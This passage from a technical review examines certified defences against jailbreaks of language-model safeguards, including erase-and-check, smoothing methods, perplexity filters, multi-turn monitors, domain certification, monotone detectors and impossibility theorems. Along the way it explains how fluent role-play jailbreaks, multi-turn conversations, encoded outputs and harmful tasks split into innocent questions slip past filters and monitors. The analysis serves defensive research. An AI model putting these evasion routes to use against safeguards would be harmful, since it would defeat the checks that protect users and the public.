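The certificate guarantees that the classifier is wrong about x′. *RS-Del* gives a similar example. "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat", so a certified radius of one forces at least one wrong answer if the task is to detect what he feels. Huang and colleagues mention this as the reason some earlier researchers certified only synonym substitutions.

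Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested the problem on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They reversed the usual attack by looking for small changes that made people see a different digit while the classifier's answer stayed the same. The classifier they chose was proven to get at least 87% of test images right under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

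A program made 100 altered images within that limit, and 40 people helped label these and other test images. The classifier matched the original labels 96% of the time, as expected from its certificate, but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers then altered 50 images by hand, still within the limit. The classifier agreed with people on 12% of these, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

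The certificate was mathematically correct, but it was a mistake to assume that every image within 0.4 of a handwritten 3 still shows a 3. Training for robustness seems to have made the problem worse, because an undefended classifier agreed with people more often than any defended one did on images altered enough that people saw a different digit. Random rotations and shifts during training helped the defended classifiers somewhat, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

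This carries over better to long texts than to short ones. Replacing two words in a 231-word film review rarely turns praise into criticism, so the radius of two in *CERT-ED* is probably safe for most reviews. Requests to a chatbot are often a single sentence, where changing one word can change whether an answer would do harm.

A smaller radius does not solve the problem, because a harmless request may be one word away from a harmful one and twenty words away from its own paraphrase. Even a radius of one word would then include the harmful request and miss the paraphrase.

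A better distance measure would solve this problem if it always placed texts with the same correct label closer together than texts with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as labelling the texts correctly. A company that had one could label any new message without error by checking whether it was closer to one known harmful request or one known harmless request. The company would then already have a perfect filter and no use for the certificate. Existing measures fall well short of this, as Herel and colleagues' test with "good" and "bad" showed.

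Erase-and-check can also flag harmless requests. It certifies only that harmful requests stay flagged, but adding words can make a harmful request harmless. If the filter flags "Write a threatening message to my sister", the procedure must also flag "Write a threatening message to my sister is a request that chatbots refuse. Can you explain why?" The extra words fit within 20 tokens, so the theorem that prevents an attacker from hiding the request also means that an honest user can't ask about it. The 520 harmless requests in Kumar and colleagues' test probably contained few sentences of this kind, though teachers, content moderators and safety researchers often write them.

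## A 2026 test of six defences against fluent harmful requests

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check have no useful guarantee against a fluent jailbreak, but they might still stop one in practice. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested both, along with four other defences, on 100 jailbreak prompts in ordinary language. Most came from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub and academic papers. The prompts relied on role play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framing. The targets were six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filters.

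The audit contains 13,800 records because the team ran the same prompts on every model with every defence, sometimes at several settings. A separate test with multi-turn conversations produced 6,000 of those records.

Before looking at the results, Pratap and colleagues wrote down what each defence assumes about an attack and predicted the results they would see if fluent jailbreaks broke that assumption. Erase-and-check, for example, assumes that the attacker has added something removable, so they predicted that erasing more text would make no difference. The success rate was 13.16% whether they erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Fixing the predictions in advance makes it harder to invent an explanation afterwards, but some were too vague to be proved wrong. For self-denoised smoothing, they predicted that results would follow the model's own behaviour, with added noise, which is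 consistent with almost any result.

### The defences with no theorem for jailbreaks

Semantic smoothing comes from Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. Like SmoothLLM, it takes a vote over several altered copies of a prompt, but it rewrites each copy instead of changing random characters. A rewrite might correct the prompt's spelling, change its tense, or translate, summarise or paraphrase it.

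Much the same team, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), proposed self-denoised smoothing in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*. They hide random words in each copy of the input and have the model fill the gaps with fluent text before it answers. They certify robustness for text classification but not against jailbreaks.

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds surprising. For a text of n tokens,

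perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens)).

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that nearly 90% of prompts with an optimised string appended scored above 1,000. Some harmless prompts, especially short ones, scored even higher, so they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 appended-string attacks, but they acknowledged that it caught none of 23 jailbreaks written by people.

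The sixth defence, a sequential monitor, watches a whole conversation and can stop it after any turn. Pratap and colleagues tested it only in the multi-turn part of the audit.

### Results on single prompts

The table shows the percentage of prompts that got a harmful answer from each model.

| Model | Undefended | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
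|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

No defence came close to solving the problem, but the means show little else. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, which left nothing to improve. The bottom row therefore depends almost entirely on Phi-4 and Granite.

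Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences sometimes backfire, because 11 of the 30 defended results are worse than the same model's undefended result. But the defences can't have caused five of those 11, which come from erase-and-check and the perplexity filter. Both only block requests, so neither can make a model answer something it would have refused. For example, DeepSeek's result went from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check in place, so something else must have differed between the runs, such as the randomness of the answers, the settings or the judge's verdicts.

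The perplexity column supports this. The perplexity detector never fired in 3,000 records, but Phi-4's rate was 13 points lower than without it. A cruder rule in the same filter blocked 803 records and might explain that drop, but it can't explain why Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5%.

The largest increase was Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. If the defence had no effect, a rise this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so one such result among 30 comparisons isn't surprising. Robey and colleagues had also warned that some judges count a model's confused reply to a garbled prompt as a successful jailbreak.

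The effect might still be real. Pratap and colleagues suggest that typing errors disrupt a model's refusals while leaving the request readable, and some older evidence supports this. When Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues broke up the tokens of plain harmful requests in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), the share that Vicuna answered rose from 6% to 11%.

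Granite's rate fell from 56% to 28% with self-denoised smoothing, statistically the clearest change in either vulnerable model, although the results exclude 43 of the 600 runs with this defence because they ended in errors. Even if the defence caused the whole drop, it would not delay an attacker for long. By the formula for the test set attack, someone who drew prompts at random from this collection and would accept any harmful answer would need about 3.6 tries on average instead of 1.8.

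A Llama Guard model labelled the answers and three people checked some of its labels, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. Llama Guard gave no false successes on the four models with undefended rates of 0%, so it seems to recognise ordinary refusals. Borderline answers are harder to label, and some of the prompts may lead to them. The one prompt printed in full, which Pratap and colleagues call representative, sets up a scene for later questions and calls only for a short acknowledgement, so a model that follows it exactly has not yet given any harmful help.

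### Why a faithful rewrite keeps the harm

In research on text attacks, meaning preservation was a restriction on the attacker. Semantic smoothing makes it part of the defence. Its rewrites are supposed to keep the meaning so that ordinary users still get useful answers. But the reasoning that let researchers copy a review's label to its paraphrase applies here too. If a request is harmful and T is a rewrite that preserves its meaning,

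harmful(x) = 1 implies harmful(T(x)) = 1.

The rewrite can therefore help only by making the model more likely to refuse. For example, in Jain and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing usually removed the appended string and left a plain harmful request, which the model then treated as it would any other.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, then paraphrased | Plain request, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
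| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Alpaca answered nearly all plain harmful requests, so removing the string hardly helped.

In a fluent jailbreak, the cover story is part of the meaning, so a faithful paraphrase keeps both the story and the request, and the model may well accept them again. Pratap and colleagues explain their results this way. Under semantic smoothing, Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 32% and Granite's from 56% to 62.5%. Neither rise is good evidence that rewriting helps attackers, since chance would produce differences this large about 15% and 28% of the time, respectively. The vote could also raise the rate by itself, because it amplifies whatever a model usually does with a request.

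The 2024 results look much better. Ji and colleagues tested semantic smoothing on prompts generated against the undefended models by PAIR, an automated attack that writes in ordinary language. Smoothing cut the success rate from 100% to 20% on Vicuna and from 92% to 28% on GPT-3.5. When PAIR attacked the defended Vicuna directly, smoothing cut its success rate from 76% to 34%. We would not expect such large reductions if smoothing preserved everything about a fluent jailbreak.

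This is probably because the rewrites did not preserve everything. On Vicuna, PAIR's prompts succeeded 52% of the time after spelling correction alone and 28% after summarising alone. Ji and colleagues point out that a summary can drop the fictional setting that misled the model. They trained a small network to choose the rewrites, and it learned to favour summarising and reformatting for attacks, while ordinary requests mostly got lighter edits such as spelling correction. The defence worked best where it was least faithful to the original wording and framing. However, summarising every request cut Vicuna's score on a test of following instructions from 46.8% to 29.1%, compared with 44.2% when the network chose the rewrites.

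Ji and colleagues also found that many appended strings had more meaning than they appeared to. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 prompts containing such strings, 83 of the paraphrases contained a recognisable trick, such as a request for a poem or for computer code. In the other 17, the string was gone. Paraphrasing still stopped most of these attacks, which suggests that Vicuna often refused a trick in plain English after accepting the garbled version. The audit's prompts were in plain English from the start, and people had presumably shared many of them because they worked. Pratap and colleagues don't give separate results for summaries and lighter rewrites, though these would have helped to test this explanation.

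### The defences' own published results

Most of the gap between appended strings and fluent requests was visible before the audit. The defences' developers published the results in the next table, except for the test of erase-and-check on fluent prompts, which Ji and colleagues ran.

| Defence | Appended strings | Fluent jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Success on Vicuna cut from 98% to below 1% | Success on Vicuna roughly halved |
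| Erase-and-check | At least 92% of the listed requests detected | Success on Vicuna cut from 100% to 10% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Vicuna refused 92–100% | Vicuna refused 52–86% |
| Semantic smoothing | Success on Vicuna cut from 100% to 2% | Success on Vicuna cut from 100% to 20% |
| Perplexity filter | 355 of 359 caught | 0 of 23 caught |

The audit's figures are not directly comparable with the developers' figures. The developers mostly used older models. The figures for self-denoised smoothing also come from prompts chosen because they had already succeeded, so some would probably have failed on a second try anyway. Pratap and colleagues did not select prompts by whether they worked on each model.

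Erase-and-check did well on fluent prompts in 2024 because its filter blocked a lot, but Vicuna's instruction-following score fell by half, to 22.9%. In the audit, the filter flagged either every shortened version of a prompt or none. Pratap and colleagues count 91 successful jailbreaks among the prompts with every version flagged, which is puzzling because erase-and-check should block a prompt if the filter flags even one version.

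The perplexity filter's failure is the easiest to explain, because the filter was meant to catch strange text and harmful requests in good English aren't strange. Jain and colleagues had therefore set their threshold so that every plain harmful request in their test set would pass. Even appended text is now harder to catch this way, because newer programs generate it fluently. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look instead for a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty as it processes the prompt. A request written in one consistent style may produce no such rise.

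### Conversations of several turns

An attacker can also spread a harmful goal over several harmless-looking questions. For this part of the audit, Pratap and colleagues ran 1,000 four-turn conversations on each model while a monitor scored every turn. The monitor kept a running total,

G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + ℓ_i),

where ℓ_i is positive if turn i looks more like part of an attack than ordinary conversation, and negative otherwise. It raised an alarm when the total reached a threshold. With a threshold of 2, turns that each score 0.8 would set it off on the third turn. Turns that each score −0.1 would leave the total at zero however long the conversation lasted.

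The attacks succeeded in 42.10% of conversations, and the monitor detected only 12.11% of those successes. DeepSeek, which had refused all the single prompts when undefended, gave harmful answers in 75.7% of conversations, while OLMo did so in 5.0%. A model's record on single prompts therefore poorly predicted how it would handle a longer conversation.

These figures don't show whether the monitor reduced the number of successful attacks, because the team ran no multi-turn conversations without it. They also include 523 alarms classed as false because those conversations ended without a jailbreak. But this part of the audit appears to have consisted entirely of attacks, so many of those alarms may have been correct. If the monitor stopped the conversations, some of the attacks may have failed because of it.

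The published monitor's developers reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. They had not specified how to add up evidence across turns, so Pratap and colleagues supplied the running total themselves. Pratap and colleagues also scored half of the conversations with simple keyword matching and pooled those results with a language-model scorer's. The 12.11% is a result for their version, and the original might do better.

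### The missing output filters

Pratap and colleagues wanted to study defences that act on the input, so they left out filters that check the model's answer. This is a large omission for a chatbot, because a cover story that makes a request look innocent doesn't necessarily disguise the answer.

Ji and colleagues' 2024 comparison included one such filter, which had the model screen its own answers. Against PAIR prompts prepared in advance, it did better than semantic smoothing on Llama 2 (14% attack success against 24%) and GPT-3.5 (22% against 28%), but worse on Vicuna (30% against 20%). When PAIR attacked the defended systems directly, the filter did worse than smoothing on all three models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares 15 defences that screen the input, modify it or screen the output. It also separates the average success rate from the share of goals that at least one of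 several attacks achieves.

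## Guarantees that need no starting input, and their limits

Misuse attackers gain only when a safeguard allows content it should block, yet most certificates protect decisions to block and to allow equally. A defender who needs to protect only decisions to block can get stronger guarantees, including some that hold however much the attacker adds to the input.

### One-sided protection within a radius

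In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) call the class that attackers want to escape the "sensitive" class. Their classifier gives each input a score and assigns it to the sensitive class if the score is above zero. The scoring function is convex, which means that its graph never dips below a tangent. The slope at one point therefore limits how far the score can fall as the input moves away. If an email has a score of 6 and the slope there is 2, an attacker has to move it at least 3 units before the score reaches zero.

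The network first passes the input through a simple function φ, which can stretch distances by a factor of at most Lip(φ). For any change δ to the input x,

g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − ‖∇g‖ × Lip(φ) × ‖δ‖,

where ‖∇g‖ is the steepness of g at φ(x). The right-hand side stays above zero for every change smaller than

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) × ‖∇g‖).

If φ can double distances, the radius in the example falls from 3 to 1.5. A single formula gives the radius, whereas randomized smoothing typically needs thousands of classifier runs. The radii were competitive with those of other methods on pairs of image classes and on a malware collection.

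Convexity puts no such limit on how fast the score can rise, so a tiny change may be enough to get a harmless email blocked. A defender can also enlarge every radius by lowering the threshold for the sensitive class, but at the extreme the radius is infinite and the filter blocks everything. Because r(x) is still measured from x, the certificate has the same gap as other radius-based certificates when an attacker writes something new.

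A better choice of distance can make a radius cover more of what attackers do. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured changes to a PDF file by how many branches of its internal structure they affect. One branch holds all the pages, so an attacker who inserts any number of pages from harmless documents has moved a distance of one. That step covers up to 2^1,195 different classifier inputs. Averaged over three robustness properties of this kind, the classifier provably caught 92.27% of the malicious test files. Its false-positive rate was 0.56%, compared with under 0.1% for the best ordinary PDF classifiers. Attackers who ignored the distance limits could still evade it, but they needed up to 21 times as many modifications.

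### Detectors that harmless additions cannot fool

Gröndahl and colleagues got hate speech past classifiers by adding harmless text, and spammers have long used the same trick. It can't work against a monotone detector, because additions can raise the detector's score but never lower it.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, work out when this gives a guarantee. Write P ⪯ P′ if the attacker is able to turn program P into program P′. The detector extracts features φ(P), computes a score f(φ(P)) and flags the program if the score is at least τ. It is robust if

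f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ whenever P ⪯ P′.

An attacker cannot lower the score if their changes never lower a feature and the score never falls when a feature rises. Neither condition limits the distance between the original and changed inputs, so the guarantee holds for any number of changes.

The guarantee depends on a correct list of what the attacker can do. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports. The assumption that attackers lack the source code fits criminals who rent malware from its developer. Proportions don't qualify, because adding harmless text to a file lowers the proportion of everything else in it.

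The converse theorem also holds, so every robust detector amounts to a monotone classifier applied to suitable features. The detector's own verdict can serve as the feature. If no available change turns "malicious" into "benign", an attacker can only leave the verdict as it is or move it from "benign" to "malicious". The theorem doesn't show how to find good features, but it does mean that a designer can't get this guarantee without a feature that attackers are unable to reduce.

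The monotone classifier was much worse at detecting malware. With the 40 features, ordinary boosted decision trees scored 92.3% and the monotone version 76.2% on a measure of how well a detector separates malware from other programs, where 50% is guesswork. The ordinary trees had no guarantee, yet eight automated attacks failed on 99% of the malware samples the team tried. A monotone classifier also doesn't guarantee protection if attackers can lower its features. On a standard set of several thousand features, many of which attackers can lower, the monotone trees withstood the attacks on only 73.5% of samples.

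Gimenez and colleagues also trained a network on example attacks to find combinations of features that attackers fail to reduce. If an attacker can swap one system function for an equivalent one, only the total of the two functions' counts is reliable. This network scored 93.0% and withstood attacks on 96% of samples. It has no guarantee in practice, because an attacker may know a trick that is missing from the examples.

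*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduces this drawback for Android malware detection. Its detector, MalSets, treats an app as a set of short strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. A text encoder turns each string into a list of numbers, a small network processes each list separately, and the detector keeps only the highest value at each position across the lists. This is a form of multiple-instance learning, which assumes that one bad item makes the whole set bad.

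Suppose a malicious app's highest values in two positions are 0.9 and 0.2, and an attacker adds harmless code with values of 0.1 and 0.7 in those positions. The highest values become 0.9 and 0.7. Neither has fallen, and the last step multiplies them by weights that are never negative, so the score can't fall either.

The team trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on 30 months of later apps, updating the detectors every month with labels for 400 new apps. Attackers could graft up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps onto each malicious app. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 without an attack, and the share of detected malware that the strongest attack then got past each ordinary version.

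| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version | Evasion of the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

None of the five attacks evaded any monotone version. Monotonicity still lowers MalSets' F1 score by a fifth, and Goodfellow's question about how often attackers turn up applies here too. The benefit also depends on how quickly the defender learns. In one experiment, attackers altered every malicious app until it passed, and the altered apps went into the monthly updates. The ordinary version's F1 score fell to 36.7, only slightly below MalSets' 38.4. When the attackers continued until the detector's confidence was too high for the app to go to an analyst, the ordinary version's score fell further, to 30.3.

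If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector has to give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues found this problem in 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but in only 3% when it used every string. They left out attacks that remove or disguise malicious features, which remain an open problem.

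### Whether text has evidence that a writer cannot remove

Malware suits this approach because a program stops working if it no longer calls the functions it needs. Text has few parts that are this hard to replace, since a person rewriting a blocked threat can change every word and still make the same threat. Some details are harder to change, such as a person's home address or the contact details in a scam. A filter could treat these as evidence of harm that added harmless text can't offset, although an address can be written in several ways and a scammer can get a new phone number.

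A designer could also apply the idea to whole sentences, scoring each one separately and keeping the highest score. Adding any number of harmless sentences could then never hide a threatening one. This would improve on erase-and-check, whose guarantee covers only a stated number of added tokens. But the writer could still reword the threatening sentence, or spread the threat over several sentences that look innocent individually. Like erase-and-check, the filter would also have to flag harmless texts that quote a flagged sentence, such as the victim's report to the police.

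A guarantee that covers only missed harmful content also leaves a safeguard open to attacks that cause false alarms. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) showed in *Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* that an outsider can make a safeguard block someone else's harmless requests.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

When there is no fixed starting input, a defender can try to guarantee something about the output instead. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a company that wants its chatbot to stay on one subject, such as a health-advice bot that should not help anyone with tax fraud. Their guarantee, which they call domain certification, places no limit on the prompt.

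Their method, VALID, uses two language models. A capable model L writes the answers. A much smaller guide model G, trained only on text from the permitted subject, checks them. The guide never reads the prompt, so nothing in the prompt can influence it directly. When L produces an answer y of N tokens to a prompt x, the system compares the probabilities that the two models give to y and accepts the answer only if

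log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN,

where k is a threshold that the company chooses. If the answer fails, L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines the request. An answer about tax fraud would normally fail because the guide, having read only medical text, gives it a tiny probability.

The guarantee follows in a few steps. The acceptance rule is the same as L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). On any single try, the system can return y only if L writes it and it passes the test. If y doesn't pass, the chance is zero. If it does, the chance is at most L(y|x), which the rule has just limited to 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T tries, so if M is the whole system,

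M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y) for every prompt x.

The right-hand side no longer contains the prompt, so the bound for y is the same whether an attacker writes a fluent jailbreak, a string of nonsense or anything else.

For example, take k = 3, a 20-token forbidden answer, one try, and a guide that gives each token a probability of 0.01. Then G(y) is 10^−40 and 2^60 is about 1.15 × 10^18, so the probability that the system produces that answer is at most about 10^−22.

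That is the bound for one exact string, and a harmful answer can take many forms. Let F be the set of all forbidden answers of 20 tokens, and G(F) the total probability that the guide gives them. Adding up the bounds gives

M(F|x) ≤ 2^60 × G(F).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound is useful only if G(F) is below about 10^−18. Suppose a forbidden answer allows 13 choices of token at each of its 20 positions, and the guide gives each choice a probability of 0.01. The answer then has about 1.9 × 10^22 versions, and their total probability under the guide, G(F), is 0.13^20, or about 1.9 × 10^−18. The bound for each version is about 10^−22, but the bound for the whole set is 2.2, which is above 1.

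Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable, since nobody can list the forbidden answers or even describe the set precisely. They instead collect a finite sample of forbidden answers and report the largest bound for any single one, ε. For example, they suggest that a company handling ten requests a second could aim for an ε of about 10^−9 if it can tolerate one off-topic response from the sample per year. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so that ε would allow any particular response less than once a year on average. But if the sample contained 10,000 responses, each at the limit, the bound would allow over 3,000 off-topic responses a year.

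The tests covered three narrow domains: Shakespeare's plays, computer science news, and questions about medical research. The off-topic texts included film reviews, an old Bible and general-knowledge questions. With k set so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic texts had bounds below 10^−10. That is impressive for guides with 34 million to 184 million parameters, which are tiny for language models.

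In the medical system, a tighter guarantee means rejecting more correct answers. Without a guarantee, the main model answered 73.4% of the benchmark's questions correctly. The team then counted a correct answer as a failure if the system would reject it, which lowered the score to 66.7% for ε = 10^−5 and 47.7% for ε = 10^−10. The 10^−9 bound in the illustration would therefore probably lower the score by around 20 points. More tries can recover some good answers, and the bound weakens only in proportion to the number of tries.

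Because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input, it can also approve an answer to the wrong question. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax chatbot replies "Once a year," which is sensible if the user asked how often to file a tax return but bad advice if they asked how often to shower. The guides also capture little of a sentence's meaning and may not distinguish it from its opposite, so a medical chatbot's recommendation of a dangerous dose could pass if it is written in fluent medical language.

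The method is hard to use against misuse mainly because it keeps a chatbot on its subject, and some attackers want harmful help with that subject. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow subject. Its guide would need training on chemistry, computer security and much else, and would then give harmful answers in those fields a far higher probability than one trained only on Shakespeare would.

### A bound that holds for one prompt

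Domain certification gives a guarantee about one fixed output that holds for every prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead fix one prompt and look for bounds on p, the total probability of any harmful answer to it. A defender would like a guarantee that covers every prompt and every harmful answer at once, which neither method provides.

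The simplest approach is to generate n answers and have a judge check them. If none is harmful, a standard formula, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives the upper limit

p ≤ 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − α. For 1,000 answers and 95% confidence, p is at most 0.37%. Getting the limit down to one in a million would take about 3.7 million answers. Sampling also gives a lower limit of zero until a harmful answer turns up, even if p is positive.

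Nazeri and colleagues contribute a better lower limit. A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible answers form a tree, and multiplying the token probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that answer. Their program searches for branches that are likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total can't exceed p, because the program counts only harmful answers the model could give and counts each one once. The limit is therefore still correct if the search is poor, but it is less informative.

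With a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens per test, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. The search nearly always gave a lower limit above zero, but that limit was at most about 1.3 × 10^−6 and sometimes as small as 10^−34. The upper limits from sampling were high, from 3.8% to 28.4%, because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a few answers. The true probability of a harmful answer could therefore lie anywhere in the wide range between the two limits.

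The bounds are also only as reliable as the judge that decides which answers are harmful. In three of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any item from a short list of words, so a warning that mentioned one would count too. The method also assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever comes next. That assumption fails if a model first describes a dangerous plan in general terms and then explains why it wouldn't work.

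A lower limit can disprove a claim that a model never gives harmful answers to a prompt, and developers can use the answers the search finds to retrain the model. But a misuse attacker doesn't have to use that prompt, and a reworded version has its own value of p. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts, but an average over a distribution would still not cover an attacker who searches it for the worst prompt.

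### Content that a filter cannot decode

Several theorems suggest that no filter could provide the guarantee defenders most want. Because these conclusions sound sweeping, the assumptions behind them are important.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with requests and answers that contain computer programs. Suppose a filter must decide whether to permit a program based on what the program does when it runs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm, and therefore no filter, can decide this correctly for every program, unless the rule permits all behaviours or none.

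The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and the team concedes that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, although checking what a program does is hard in practice too. It also rules out only a filter that makes no mistakes in either direction. A filter can still stop every bad program by blocking any that it can't show to be harmless, though it will also block many good ones.

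Their other theorem covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden for such a user. It also assumes that the filter reads only the output. For any permitted text a and any forbidden text b, some reversible code turns b into a. If the user asked the model to apply that code and knows how to reverse it, they can recover b from a. The filter can't rule this out from a alone, so it has to forbid a. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so the only consistent policies are to forbid everything or to permit everything.

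This argument proves less than it seems to because it treats a possible disguise as an actual one. A filter that reads the request along with the answer can often tell whether the user asked for a code, and the team says the strict result doesn't apply to such filters. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier works this way. The user also has to find a code that makes the forbidden text look innocent without knowing that text in advance. A company could avoid the problem altogether by allowing only outputs from a preapproved list, though the model would then be little more than a lookup table.

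Domain certification would block most coded answers, because the guide gives gibberish a very low probability. But if a code turned forbidden text into ordinary sentences on the permitted subject, those sentences could pass. The bound would still hold, because it covers exact strings and not what a reader can extract from them.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to reach similar conclusions. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message. A puzzle is quick to make, but opening it takes a long, fixed series of computing steps that nobody can skip. If a model has time to open the puzzle and a filter that uses less computing doesn't, the filter can't find the instructions inside.

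The puzzle must also look like a harmless prompt. An ordinary request can take many forms, and the choice among them is partly arbitrary. The construction uses the hidden message to make those arbitrary choices, so the prompt looks like any other harmless one and the model can still recover the message. The theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

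This result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally accept. It also assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model, and that the model opens such puzzles and follows the instructions inside. The team admits that the model it constructs may behave in a contrived way. Two further theorems drop the limit on the filter's speed, so that any filter running in polynomial time (roughly, any practical one) fails. But they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either through a secret key that the two share or through a public key that lets anyone send the model hidden messages.

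Ball and colleagues prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient output filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter is more powerful than the model. The proof depends on the assumption that harm itself is hard to recognise, as in their example of a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. The theorem therefore casts little doubt on a filter with one narrow task, such as recognising detailed instructions for a particular weapon, provided that the answer is in plain language.

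They also consider filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it. If a watermark (a hidden statistical signal in text) can survive a given set of edits, an attacker's hidden message can survive a filter that makes only those edits. As with semantic smoothing, the filter is limited in the edits it can make because it must keep the meaning of ordinary requests.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorems show that some models would defeat every such filter, but they don't show how well filters work on the models that companies sell. They also don't rule out safeguards that use a model's internal workings, such as the first check in Cunningham and colleagues' final system. The theorems therefore don't apply to that system, but this doesn't prove it is secure.

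### Harm assembled from harmless answers

A filter could decode everything correctly and still fail, because an attacker may never need a forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues point out that people can divide a harmful task into parts, ask about each part in a separate conversation and combine the answers themselves. The company may be right to give each answer. In the multi-turn attacks in the 2026 audit, a monitor could examine the whole exchange in one place, but here no single conversation contains the plan.

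In the most extreme version of the argument, a model with only two permitted outputs could pass on a forbidden text one bit at a time. This assumes that the model will write the text internally and encode it on request, and that no filter blocks those requests. Sending 2,000 characters at eight bits each would take 16,000 requests, which a company that monitors user accounts ought to notice.

The attacker also has to know how the parts fit together. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet doesn't help an attacker, who would have to know the text already to ask for the right letters. The risk is greatest from attackers who understand the overall plan but lack a few pieces of it. Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing from computer security, for example by monitoring users and using access controls to keep untrusted inputs away from sensitive tools and data.

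A year later, much the same team proposed a way to measure the problem. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, ask how much a set of answers increases an attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a harmful question. If the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009, also ninefold, counts as only 0.02 because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. The measure doesn't depend on whether any single answer looks harmful, so it can detect a failure that a harm judge reading one answer at a time would miss.

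One experiment used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. A small attacking model broke each question into innocent-looking ones and put those to a larger model. This attack leaked more information on average than an automated jailbreak in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in three. It also triggered the filters less often.

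The same measure gives a guarantee if a safeguard limits the expected leakage from any one answer to ε, whatever the attacker asks. The expected leakage from k answers is then at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another, which is zero in the simplest cases. In those cases, to guarantee a total of at most 0.5 over 100 answers, a company would have to set ε no higher than 0.005.

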